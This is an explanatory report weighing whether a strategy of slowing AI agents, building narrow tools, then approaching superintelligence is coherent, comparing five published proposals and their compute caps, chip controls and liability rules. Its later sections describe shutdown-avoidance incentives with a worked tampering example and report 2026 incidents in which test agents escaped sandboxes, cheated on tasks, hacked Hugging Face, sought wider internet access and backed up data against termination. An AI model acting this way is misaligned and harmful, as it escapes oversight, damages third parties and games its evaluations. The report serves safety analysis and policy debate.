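# Slowing AI Agents First, Then Building Narrow Tools, Then Approaching Superintelligence: Is the Strategy Coherent?

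## What is the proposed order, and what would make it coherent?

The proposed order for developing artificial intelligence (AI) has three steps. First, developers and governments hold back agentic AI, meaning systems, or "agents", that pursue a goal over many steps and act with little human direction. Second, they get the benefits of AI from narrow tools instead, which predict or design something at a person's request and leave the decision to that person. Third, they slowly approach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Some people who favour the first two steps would never take the third.

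Few writers state all three steps together, so this report reconstructs the sequence from several proposals, each of which differs from it somewhere. The physicist Aguirre (2025) comes close in *Keep the Future Human*. He would block AI that combines autonomy, generality and greater-than-human intelligence, build controllable tools, and consider stronger systems only after the science and governance are ready. A reconstruction can have faults that none of its sources has, so an objection to the sequence does not automatically count against Aguirre or anyone else.

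A coding agent is an example of what the first step would slow. A programmer sets a goal, such as translating a large program from one programming language into another. The agent reads the files, writes new code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, for hours or days, without anyone approving each step. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists a job of this kind among the things that current AI can do with a large amount of computing: moving Bun, a 500,000-line codebase, from the language Zig to Rust in under two weeks.

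AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, is an example of the narrow tools in the second step. A biologist enters a protein's amino acid sequence and gets back a predicted three-dimensional shape. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classes it as superhuman because its predictions are more accurate than those of the most capable scientists. AlphaFold does nothing else, and the biologist decides what to do with the shape.

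Nothing that exists illustrates the third step: a system better than all human researchers. Genewein and colleagues suggest imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. (The date closes a loophole. Experts with better technology might first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem.)

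### Agency, breadth and ability

The key terms have no settled meanings. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no widely accepted definition of an agent, and the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and use of software tools. Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree, with five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) instead ranks systems by level of autonomy. Older machine-learning systems are at level 0 and chatbots that follow direct instructions are at level 1. Agents begin at level 2, where they manage multi-step tasks under human oversight, and at level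 4 they work independently. A rule that slows agents has to set a threshold on a scale like this, and the scale doesn't determine which level to choose.

Narrow AI performs one task or works in one field. Aguirre ties this to predictability. A top chess program makes moves that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. General AI handles many kinds of task, including some it wasn't trained for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means general AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but the required level of performance varies by definition. The DeepMind definition, from Genewein and colleagues, puts AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Aguirre's "full" AGI performs essentially all of them at or above the level of top experts. A halt at AGI would therefore begin much sooner under the DeepMind definition than under Aguirre's. *Artificial General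 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to such differences in definition.

Agency, breadth and ability are separate dimensions, so a system that is not an agent is not necessarily narrow. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates autonomy, generality and performance separately. In the table that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts from their work, AlphaFold and superintelligence both have the top performance rating, but of the two, only AlphaFold is classed as narrow.

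Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, go further and score individual systems from 0 to 5 on each of four properties. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the power to change the surroundings. An AI financial adviser that executes trades has more efficacy than one that recommends them, even if both know the same things about markets. The other two properties are how complex a goal the system can handle and how many domains it works in.

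| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with software tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These grades are two authors' judgements about systems that are now old, and the one-grade difference in autonomy between AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 is weak evidence. The Waymo car is a better example, because it is two grades more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but narrower, since it can only drive. The two language models have the same breadth, and the one with software tools scores higher on everything else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one underlying model can have very different profiles, depending on where people use it and on its scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and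 repeated turns. Adding scaffolding can turn a general question-answerer into an agent without anyone training a new model.

High ability does not require agency either. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, gives language translation as its example of a safe service that could become superintelligent.

All of this shows that the dimensions are conceptually distinct. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments whose scenarios raise an AI system's autonomy without changing its efficacy, generality or goal complexity. This is easy to do in a written scenario, but whether engineers can do it with real systems is an empirical question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give some reason to doubt it, writing that stronger reasoning may increase autonomy and goal complexity together.

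The distinction shows that the first two steps omit general systems that only answer questions. Such a system is not an agent, so the first step does not apply to it, and it is not narrow, so the second step does not call for it. Yet it may be the most useful AI that most people ever use. "Tool AI" is a better term for the second step, since a tool may be narrow or general so long as people make the decisions and take the actions. Aguirre uses "tool" even more broadly. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay Keep The Future Human, he counts general but passive "oracles" as tools. He also counts a bot that bids in auctions by itself, because it is neither general nor especially capable. A rule against all agents would cover the bidding bot, but Aguirre's rule would not, because it targets the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence.

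### Slowdown, pause and ban

"Hold back" and "approach slowly" can each mean several policies. A slowdown lowers the rate of progress, a pause stops progress for a limited time, and a ban prohibits something with no end date. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed a slowdown in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

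A slowdown, a pause and a ban would delay AI development by different amounts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes three years. If a slowdown cut growth to about 3.2-fold a year, the square root of ten, the same increase would take six years. With a two-year pause followed by growth at the old rate, it would take five years, or less if chips and algorithms improved during the pause and developers exploited those improvements all at once when it ended (writers on AI call this build-up an overhang). A ban would prevent the increase unless someone lifted or broke it. Compute is only a rough measure of ability, so these figures illustrate how the policies differ and are not forecasts.

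A proposal can also mix the policies. Aguirre sets no date for reopening the gates he wants closed, so his proposal is a ban, but he names conditions under which humanity might reconsider.

### Six tests of coherence

A plan is coherent when its parts fit together and each step leaves the next one possible. Applying this definition to the proposed sequence gives six tests.

1. Someone can define each step. A regulator or an engineer must be able to tell which systems a step covers. Borderline cases are tolerable if the definition sorts most systems correctly.
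2. The sequence can start from where the world is now. Companies already offer agents, and an OpenAI model has already attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it, as Schneider notes. A plan that presupposes a world without capable agents cannot begin.
3. Each step produces what the next one needs. If the approach to superintelligence requires a dependable method of alignment (making a system's goals and conduct match what people intend), then an earlier step has to yield that method. A better protein predictor would not.
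4. There is an exit condition, a stated test that developers must pass before the next step may begin. "When it is safe" will not do unless somebody says what evidence would show it.
5. Failing partway is no worse than never starting. Suppose careful developers hold back for five years, careless ones do not, and the agreement then collapses. The careless developers now lead, and the world would have done better without the plan.
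6. The reason for the first step does not forbid the last.

The sixth needs explanation. Suppose people slow agents because nobody can control a system that outthinks its makers and acts on its own. That reason applies even more strongly to a superintelligence, whenever it is built. A defender can reply that nobody can control such systems yet, but research may change that. The defender can also reply that the last step might produce something other than an agent, with superhuman ability but no goals of its own.

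In his essay, Aguirre calls the type of superhuman general AI that companies now pursue "inherently uncontrollable", so waiting seems unlikely to solve the problem. He also allows that humanity may one day choose to build systems that are more like "wise and powerful benefactors" than tools. These claims are consistent if the later systems are of a different type, or if they could be safe without anyone controlling them. He hopes such systems would be benevolent but does not argue that they would be.

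A plan that passed all six tests could still be infeasible or undesirable. It is feasible if companies and governments would carry out the sequence and keep to it even when a rival does not. It is desirable if the result would be worth what it gives up. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost", so even a coherent plan that everyone obeyed could be a mistake. Coherence and feasibility overlap somewhat, because the second, third and fifth tests depend on facts about the world. But the second test, for example, requires only that a first move exist, and whether anyone will make it is a question of feasibility. One step could also be a good idea even if the sequence as a whole fails, and someone might support slowing agents without having any view about superintelligence.

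### An illustration with probabilities

Critics of plans with many steps often multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first step has a 0.5 chance of success, that the second has a 0.6 chance given success at the first, and that the third has a 0.5 chance given success at both. The chance that all three succeed is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Multiplying the chances of each step is valid only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A world that has managed to slow agents has probably learned something about how rivals can reach agreements and check on one another, so the second step should be more likely to succeed than it would be in isolation. Multiplying the isolated figures would therefore give too low a product. The estimate also depends on how the plan is divided. Ten steps with a 0.8 chance each give a product of about 0.11, but dividing the same plan differently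 might give a very different impression of its chances.

Even if the 0.15 is correct, the sequence could still be a good bet, depending on how good the alternatives are and what happens in the other 85 per cent of cases. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for complete success, suppose that never starting is worth 0.3. The values below are invented, like the chances.

| Where the sequence ends | Chance | Value if partial success helps | Value if failure does harm |
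|---|---|---|---|
| First step fails | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| First succeeds, second fails | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| First two succeed, third fails | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| All three succeed | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.47 | 0.285 |

The sequence is worth 0.47 if partial success helps, which is clearly better than never starting, and 0.285 if failure does harm, which is slightly worse. The chance of complete success is 0.15 in both columns. The columns differ on the fifth test, whether failing partway leaves the world worse off than never starting. A third option worth 0.5 would beat the sequence in either case.

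The third row also covers two different events. The third step might fail because a superintelligence escapes human control, or because people look at the evidence and decide to stay with their tools. The second event is hardly a failure for those who would approach superintelligence only if it proves safe. If they also count as a success every world that completes the first two steps and then stops safely, the chance they care about could be as high as 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30.

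## Who has proposed it, and where do their versions differ?

Five proposals come close to the sequence. Two are by physicists, Aguirre and Max Tegmark of MIT. The nonprofit ControlAI wrote another, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his own in 2023. The fifth appeared in October 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality. All five would block the most dangerous systems but let people keep using limited ones. They disagree about how long the block should last and what, if anything, should follow.

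Their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be. Aguirre and Tegmark both helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Aguirre also endorses ControlAI's plan, and Tegmark expects international coordination to develop along the lines it sets out.

### Closing the gates

Aguirre would close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Self-driving cars, personal assistants of limited ability and passive question-answering systems each lack one of these properties, so he would regulate them but not stop them.

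He uses different measures for the two gates. He wants the prohibition on superintelligence to be as unambiguous as possible, because rival countries must be able to check that nobody is building it. He therefore bases it on computation, which is easy to count. He would start with a cap of 10²⁷ operations (single additions or multiplications) on the total computation behind any model's output. He puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the cap would allow about fifty times as much.

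A second cap limits a system's speed to 10²⁰ operations per second. Without it, a model that stayed within the first cap could still reason far faster than the people overseeing it. The speed cap looks very generous for ordinary language models, which Aguirre estimates need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to keep pace with human reading and writing. It is much tighter for models that reason at length before they answer. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 would have needed about 10²⁰ operations per second, the same as the cap, to solve a set of visual puzzles as fast as a competent person.

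Enforcement would rely on the chips. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and Aguirre wants them to build in controls like the ones that let Apple lock a stolen phone. One control would check a chip's location by having a monitoring station send it a message and time the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within a millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. Another control would license a chip for a fixed amount of computation, after which it would need new permission. A regulator could switch off a model by refusing that permission.

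The caps would become less effective as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation image-recognition systems need to reach the same performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the leading general models improved at that rate, the cap of 10²⁷ would have to fall to about 10²⁵ in five years, half of what GPT-4 used, to keep blocking the same abilities. Aguirre accepts that in that case a limit on computation might not stay useful for long, and regulators might have to test for abilities or risks directly.

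AGI is harder to define than a quantity of computation, so for that gate Aguirre relies first on liability. Anyone who builds or runs a system at the triple intersection would be responsible for the harm it does, even if no one could show that they had been careless. Executives could be personally liable, in some cases under criminal law. Developers could be exempt from these rules if they showed that their system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre starts with liability because it could be put in place quickly. A legislature could clarify it without first writing detailed technical standards, whereas the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. Licensing would follow, and developers of the most capable systems would have to give numerical safety guarantees before they began.

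A company that can prove its system controllable may therefore pass through the gate to AGI. The computation limit could also be raised. An appendix to Keep The Future Human would let an international agency raise it if the agency judged this safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". The condition is clear, but nobody can currently meet it because no such guarantee exists for any large neural network.

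Aguirre would keep a great deal legal, including passive oracles, narrow systems of any strength, and general systems at human level but not above it. Engineers could also combine such systems into a general and highly capable whole, provided that people could follow what passed between the parts. For any system that acts by itself, he wants a guarantee, which he defines as a number for the probability of something happening plus a reason to believe the number.

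He leaves open how long this would last. In the chapter on tools in Keep The Future Human, he imagines that humanity chooses not to replace itself with machines "at least for a while". Later it might build a form of AGI that people can really control, or even let machines run the world if it became convinced that they would do a better job and treat people well. He insists that humanity as a whole should decide.

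Aguirre's first step is narrower than the sequence's because it does not restrict most agents. He also admits that the boundary may not hold, because developers who try hard to increase one of the three properties tend to increase the others too. For example, a very capable general system might be easy to turn into an autonomous one.

### Tools now, AGI when someone can certify it

Tegmark wrote *The Hopium Wars* (2024) against a strategy that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips away from its adversaries, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Tegmark calls this a suicide race because, if nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either builds it, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

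If building AGI is suicidal, each government has a selfish reason to stop its own companies, so the first step can begin without a treaty. Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt national safety standards for AI separately, as they did for medicines and aircraft. They would then have a reason to harmonise their standards and press other countries to adopt them, so that companies couldn't avoid them by moving abroad.

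Tegmark's argument works only if both governments are as pessimistic about control as he is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a controlled AGI at +1, loss of control at −9 and no AGI at 0. If its rival abstains, it gains from building AGI only if it thinks the chance of keeping control is above 90 per cent. A government that values loss of control at −1 would build at anything above 50 per cent. Leaders who expect to keep control will see an ordinary arms race, and this is where Amodei disagrees with Tegmark. According to Tegmark, advocates of the entente agree that smarter-than-human machines could take over, but predict that they will keep control of theirs.

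He gives two main reasons for his pessimism. First, most work called alignment trains a language model not to *say* harmful things, which may not change what it is disposed to do. Second, the first AGI will probably be a language model with scaffolding, and research on controlling such hybrids is primitive. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish an actual plan. These were his views in October 2024, and new research could change them.

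Tegmark defines tool AI as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals", without reference to autonomy or generality. He counts self-driving cars as tools. He also counts today's military AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of it. An agent that worked alone for a week would qualify if its makers could show they controlled it. Tegmark's proposal therefore has no separate step for slowing agents, and he wants to go "full steam ahead" with whatever meets the standards.

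Tool AI is also controllable by definition, which doesn't show that useful systems will meet his strict standard. He points out that regulators approve a jet engine only if its failure rate is below one in a million hours, and that they hold nuclear reactors to less than one meltdown in a million years of operation. He wants AGI to come with figures of that kind. Engineers can estimate an engine's failure rate because they understand its parts and have run many engines for a long time. Neither is true of AGI, so its developers would need another way to estimate its failure rate.

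He favours mathematical proof. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* reports that he described the procedure in a talk in Lisbon in November 2024. People write a specification of what a tool must and must not do. A powerful AI that nobody trusts then writes the tool's code and a proof that the code meets the specification. People run a check on the proof, which is much easier than finding one, so they never need to understand the code.

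This helps with the second step but complicates the order of the steps. The AI that writes the code and the proofs has to be very capable at programming and mathematics, and by assumption nobody trusts it. If it is close to AGI, building safe tools depends on the kind of system that the first step holds back. Tegmark could answer that a passive theorem-prover in a sealed laboratory would be enough, which seems plausible for small programs. It is less clear for a tool whose specification has to define what counts as harming a patient.

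In Lisbon he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", which sounds like a permanent rejection. His essay is milder. It compares AGI to a drug that regulators have not yet approved, and he expects companies to work on control because approval would be so profitable. The pause would cover deployment, as well as the development of any AGI that might prove uncontrollable. He thinks beneficial AGI would be worth waiting "another couple of decades" for. He also opposes rushing, even by people who say they are being careful. His later post, quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, divides people who work on AI safety into two camps over whether to race to superintelligence "safely".

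Tegmark says little about superintelligence itself, but he does say that an aligned AGI must keep its goals even as it improves itself far beyond human level. A regulator who approved such an AGI would in effect be approving its successors too, so in his version the approach to superintelligence might be a single decision.

### Twenty years without superintelligence

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), has three phases, which consist mostly of institutions. In Phase 0, Safety, individual countries immediately pass laws against developing AI that nobody can control, meant to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. In Phase 1, Stability, international bodies keep rivalry between states or defection from undoing the restrictions. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers build a science of intelligence, with ways to measure it, and learn to engineer AI that is safe by design. The goal is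 "transformative AI under human control".

The rules of Phase 0 target four things.

- AI systems may not improve other AI systems.
- They may not be capable of breaking out of the environment in which they run.
- Developers may not build "unbounded" systems, whose abilities they cannot limit or predict in advance.
- General intelligence must stay below a ceiling, so that no system becomes superhuman across general tasks.

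Like Tegmark's definition, this list leaves out autonomy. A modest agent that schedules deliveries could satisfy all four rules, while a system that never acted on its own could break one by being too general and another if its makers couldn't tell what it was able to do. The rules fit the third step better than the first because they block the ways ordinary AI could become superintelligence.

The rule against AI that improves AI is the most contentious, and commenters on *A Narrow Path* argued over whether it is too onerous. Read broadly, it would forbid an AI engineer to use an ordinary coding assistant at work, or a company to train a small model on text that a larger one had written. Read narrowly, it would cover only systems that do AI research by themselves, so a company could avoid it by keeping a person nominally in charge. ControlAI would need to draw a line between these readings.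 The broad rule is much easier to check but far more burdensome.

Narrow AI development continues throughout ControlAI's plan. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder and director discusses the benefits of narrow AI and presents the report as a plan for humanity to survive superintelligence and flourish. However, the plan does not depend on narrow AI tools. Its last phase requires a science of intelligence, which people could in principle develop with or without a better AlphaFold. Under ControlAI's plan, the knowledge for the third step would therefore come from a research programme.

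The twenty years are a minimum, and the plan achieves them only "with correct execution". They are meant to leave time for the international institutions of Phase 1, and nothing in the plan's summary permits superintelligence once they have passed. The plan's eventual goal is "transformative" AI, which usually means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI could fall well short of superintelligence, or it could include superintelligence if people had learned to control it.

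Aguirre compares ControlAI's plan with his own. ControlAI would pass all frontier development through a single international entity and rely on outright bans, whereas he relies on graduated restrictions and companies' fear of being sued. He would support either plan but thinks ControlAI's needs even more political will. If negotiations over an international body broke down, Aguirre's liability rules would still work in any country that had passed them. But companies that operated elsewhere, or were willing to risk being sued, could ignore them.

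### Changing people before building superintelligence

Yudkowsky's proposal and the LessWrong plan would both first produce minds capable of building a superintelligence safely, a step the other three lack. Both rest on the suspicion that present-day humans are not capable of this, however long they wait.

In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted a cap on the computation anyone could use to train an AI, to be lowered over the years as algorithms became more efficient. This would ban general AI whether or not it was an agent, including a chatbot that only answered questions, if the training run was large enough.

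Yudkowsky was willing to consider one exception to the ban, for AI that learns only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, as AlphaFold does. Under this exception, developers could not train the system on internet text and would have to stop before it began to talk or plan. He said he would give up the exception at once if it complicated the ban. Aguirre and Tegmark, by contrast, see tools as the plan's main attraction and much of the reason people would accept it.

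Yudkowsky, by contrast, has suggested using biology mainly to enhance human intelligence, so that more capable researchers can work on alignment. He guessed in the *Time* article that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take thirty years or more. Smarter people might do it faster or notice mistakes that others would miss. Superintelligence remains a possible but distant goal. The suggestion also gives the second step a specific purpose, since a narrow biological tool might help with the enhancement. But no one has shown how to make adults much more intelligent, and children with enhanced genes would need decades to grow up.

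The LessWrong plan's author takes nearly the opposite view of how long a ban can last, expecting any delay to end within a handful of years because hardware gets cheaper, secrets leak, and whoever breaks a ban gains an enormous advantage. The author calls tool AI "mandatory in the short term" and "insufficient in the long term", and argues that for now developers should confine AI to obedient tools, with general agents permitted only up to a safe level of power and under strict controls. The author thinks the best available way to delay is for a government to take over the leading AI laboratories, though even that might gain only two or three years.

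If superintelligence will arrive regardless, somebody has to be able to deal with it. The plan is to create digital people, conscious beings in software who share human values and empathy. Researchers could make them by scanning human brains or build them from scratch. Because they are software, they could copy themselves, run faster than a biological brain, restore themselves from backups and improve their own design. A rogue AI would then face opponents who had a head start at self-improvement. In this version, humanity or part of it is meant to become the superintelligence gradually. The author proposes a ladder of intelligence on which each level can understand the levels just above and below it, all the way down to unmodified humans.

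The author also warns that minds that can edit themselves may compete by removing whatever slows them down, including their values. The author therefore argues that researchers should study digital people in controlled laboratories and not put them to work, both because they might be dangerous and because forcing a conscious being to work is slavery. This is awkward because digital people are supposed to get far enough ahead to defend everyone else, but they would lack the competitive pressure that usually makes someone get ahead.

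The dates are a bigger problem. In late 2024, the author wanted society to prepare for the possibility that AI could do nearly all computer work within five years, by 2029. A three-year delay would extend that to 2032. But the same author predicts the first complete scan of a human brain, down to its connections, for the mid-2030s, and a working emulation perhaps two years after that. On those dates, digital people would arrive about five years too late. Faster AI progress might bring the scans forward, and researchers might build a digital person without any scan, but in the bad case the plan was written for, the delay is too short to develop digital people.

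### Agreement on tools, disagreement on the destination

The five proposals agree on extreme cases. All of them allow AlphaFold, though Yudkowsky does so reluctantly, and all of them would stop a company that tried to build an autonomous superhuman AGI today. They differ on cases in between, such as a coding agent that works alone for days on a large program, like the one that translated Bun.

Aguirre would ask how close this agent comes to the triple intersection and would hold its developer strictly liable if it got there. Tegmark would ask for evidence that the developer can control it. ControlAI's rules would apply to it if the program it worked on was another AI system, or if nobody could predict the agent's capabilities. The LessWrong plan would permit it below some level of power, in a secure environment. These four could let the agent run, on different conditions. Yudkowsky would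 consider the size of the training run behind it, and would object to the underlying model even if it never ran as an agent. Most of these proposals would slow agentic AI, but none of them has that as its actual rule.

| Proposal | What stops | What continues | For how long | Is superintelligence a destination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once | Narrow AI, passive oracles, general AI up to human level | No date; until science and governance are ready | Optional, and humanity as a whole decides |
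| Tegmark, *The Hopium Wars* | AGI without a numerical safety guarantee | Any AI that people can control, including some agents | Until AGI passes; perhaps two decades | Not a stated goal; approved AGI might lead to it |
| ControlAI, *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence and the routes to it, such as AI that improves AI | Narrow AI and general AI below a ceiling | At least 20 years | The goal is transformative AI under human control |
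| Yudkowsky | Large training runs of general AI | Possibly AI for biology alone | Indefinitely | Perhaps, after enhanced humans have solved alignment |
| LessWrong plan | Powerful general agents, outside strict controls | Obedient tools and limited agents | A few years | Yes, in the form of digital people |

The last column varies most because the proposals rest on different views of the danger. ControlAI and Tegmark treat the lack of control as a gap in knowledge that research could close, so they want people to wait until somebody knows how to control a far more capable system. Yudkowsky also thinks the problem is soluble in principle, but he doubts that people of ordinary ability will solve it. Aguirre thinks it may have no solution for the type of system that companies are building now. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if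 the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not exercise control. He thinks waiting might reveal another type of system, or it might show that humanity should never take the third step.

The LessWrong plan departs furthest from the sequence because its author does not believe that people can refuse superintelligence. If it is coming anyway, delaying it is useful only for what people do in the meantime, and a plan that ended with narrow tools would fail to deal with it. Ending there would be reasonable if people could refuse indefinitely, as Aguirre hopes.

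## Why start with agents, and can they be slowed separately?

The reason for slowing agents first is an argument about goals that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A system that pursues a goal chooses actions by how much they help it reach that goal. Getting more computing power, gaining access to other systems, and preventing people from switching the system off or changing its goal would help with almost any goal. A system that plans well will therefore tend to take such steps unless something counts against them, even if it has no malice or wish to survive. Writers on AI call this tendency instrumental convergence.

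In an invented example, an agent scores 1 if it finishes a task and 0 if it doesn't. It has a 0.8 chance of finishing if nobody interferes, and there is a 0.1 chance that somebody will switch it off first, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Disabling the switch would raise that to 0.8, a gain of 0.08. Overseers can cancel the gain by penalizing tampering. If they subtract 0.5 whenever they catch the agent tampering, and they catch it half the time, the average penalty is 0.25, which is more than the gain. If they catch it one time in ten, the average penalty is 0.05, and the agent still scores higher by tampering. A more capable agent will probably be harder to catch, so the same penalty deters it less.

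Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They showed that in many simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. The theorem assumes a perfect planner and covers most possible goals, but developers train imperfect systems towards goals they choose. It therefore makes the worry reasonable without showing that any actual system will behave this way.

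The argument does not apply to a system that only answers questions, provided its training rewards accurate answers and nothing else. Its score depends on the answer it has just given, so disabling a switch could not raise that score later. But if a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, the chatbot's answers become a means of influencing what people do next, even though it only produces text. A tool can also give bad advice, but a person has to decide to act on it before it does any harm.

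### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but the agents found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. When they could not solve their tasks, they looked for solutions on outside services. Between 10 and 12 July they took control of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

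METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated with Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of how the behaviour developed during training, from May onwards, is therefore mostly OpenAI's own.

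The attack gained the agents nothing. Most of them had already got the answer to their task by cheating, but the agents kept attacking for days because they had read that the test also checked *how* an agent found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes a less serious incident, which OpenAI disclosed in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify a person from biographical clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed that the question came from a well-known benchmark and looked there for the answer, again without success. It then tested its network connection, found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot outside the company. After a trial question, it sent the chatbot 18 more. Fourteen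 contained clues from the task, and in the other four the agent asked how to get wider internet access.

Other incidents involved public websites. OpenAI's agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked. They also found developer keys at the Department of Education, although they gathered only public information, according to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The AI evaluator Transluce says that agents apparently from OpenAI also tried and failed to hack into one of the department's sites, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. On a German wiki, agents posted about getting around their restrictions and preserving information in case they were terminated. When an administrator began deleting the pages, one agent made a longer-lasting backup,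 according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

The problem extends beyond one company. Anthropic found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and a July 2026 report by the Anadolu Agency puts the number of organisations breached at three. The Los Angeles Times reports that several other AI companies have disclosed incidents. According to an Axios story retold in RBC-Ukraine's *Компанія OpenAI призупинила навчання своїх ШІ моделей через безпеку*, OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure is hard to interpret because it comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts, and some of the cases resemble tests in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents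 caused no known harm.

### Agency and poor containment

Tech Policy Press' *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's Rogue Agent Isn't Alignment* treats the July breach as a lesson about security. It argues that the internet was built for people, but agents now use it on their own, so companies will have to secure it together. OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

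There is a lot of evidence of poor containment. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were exchanging messages and had forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had also switched off many of the protections it uses in its products. It had software for reading the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

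It also measured how often the agents compromise infrastructure under different conditions. With the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. These were still agents, so agency alone does not produce an attack. But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs many agents. If the rate fell from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, for example, at least one of 1,200 agents would still be likely to misbehave. In July, a single agent's discovery was enough, because that agent could post the method for the others to copy.

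Other details do concern agency. The agents rarely gave up. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had correctly solved before the incident made up 22 per cent of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This closely matches Omohundro and Bostrom's predictions, since the agents gathered resources before they had a specific use for them. One agent hesitated to attack a system outside its task, but did so after another agent posted a go-ahead with a deadline. Others refused to take part.

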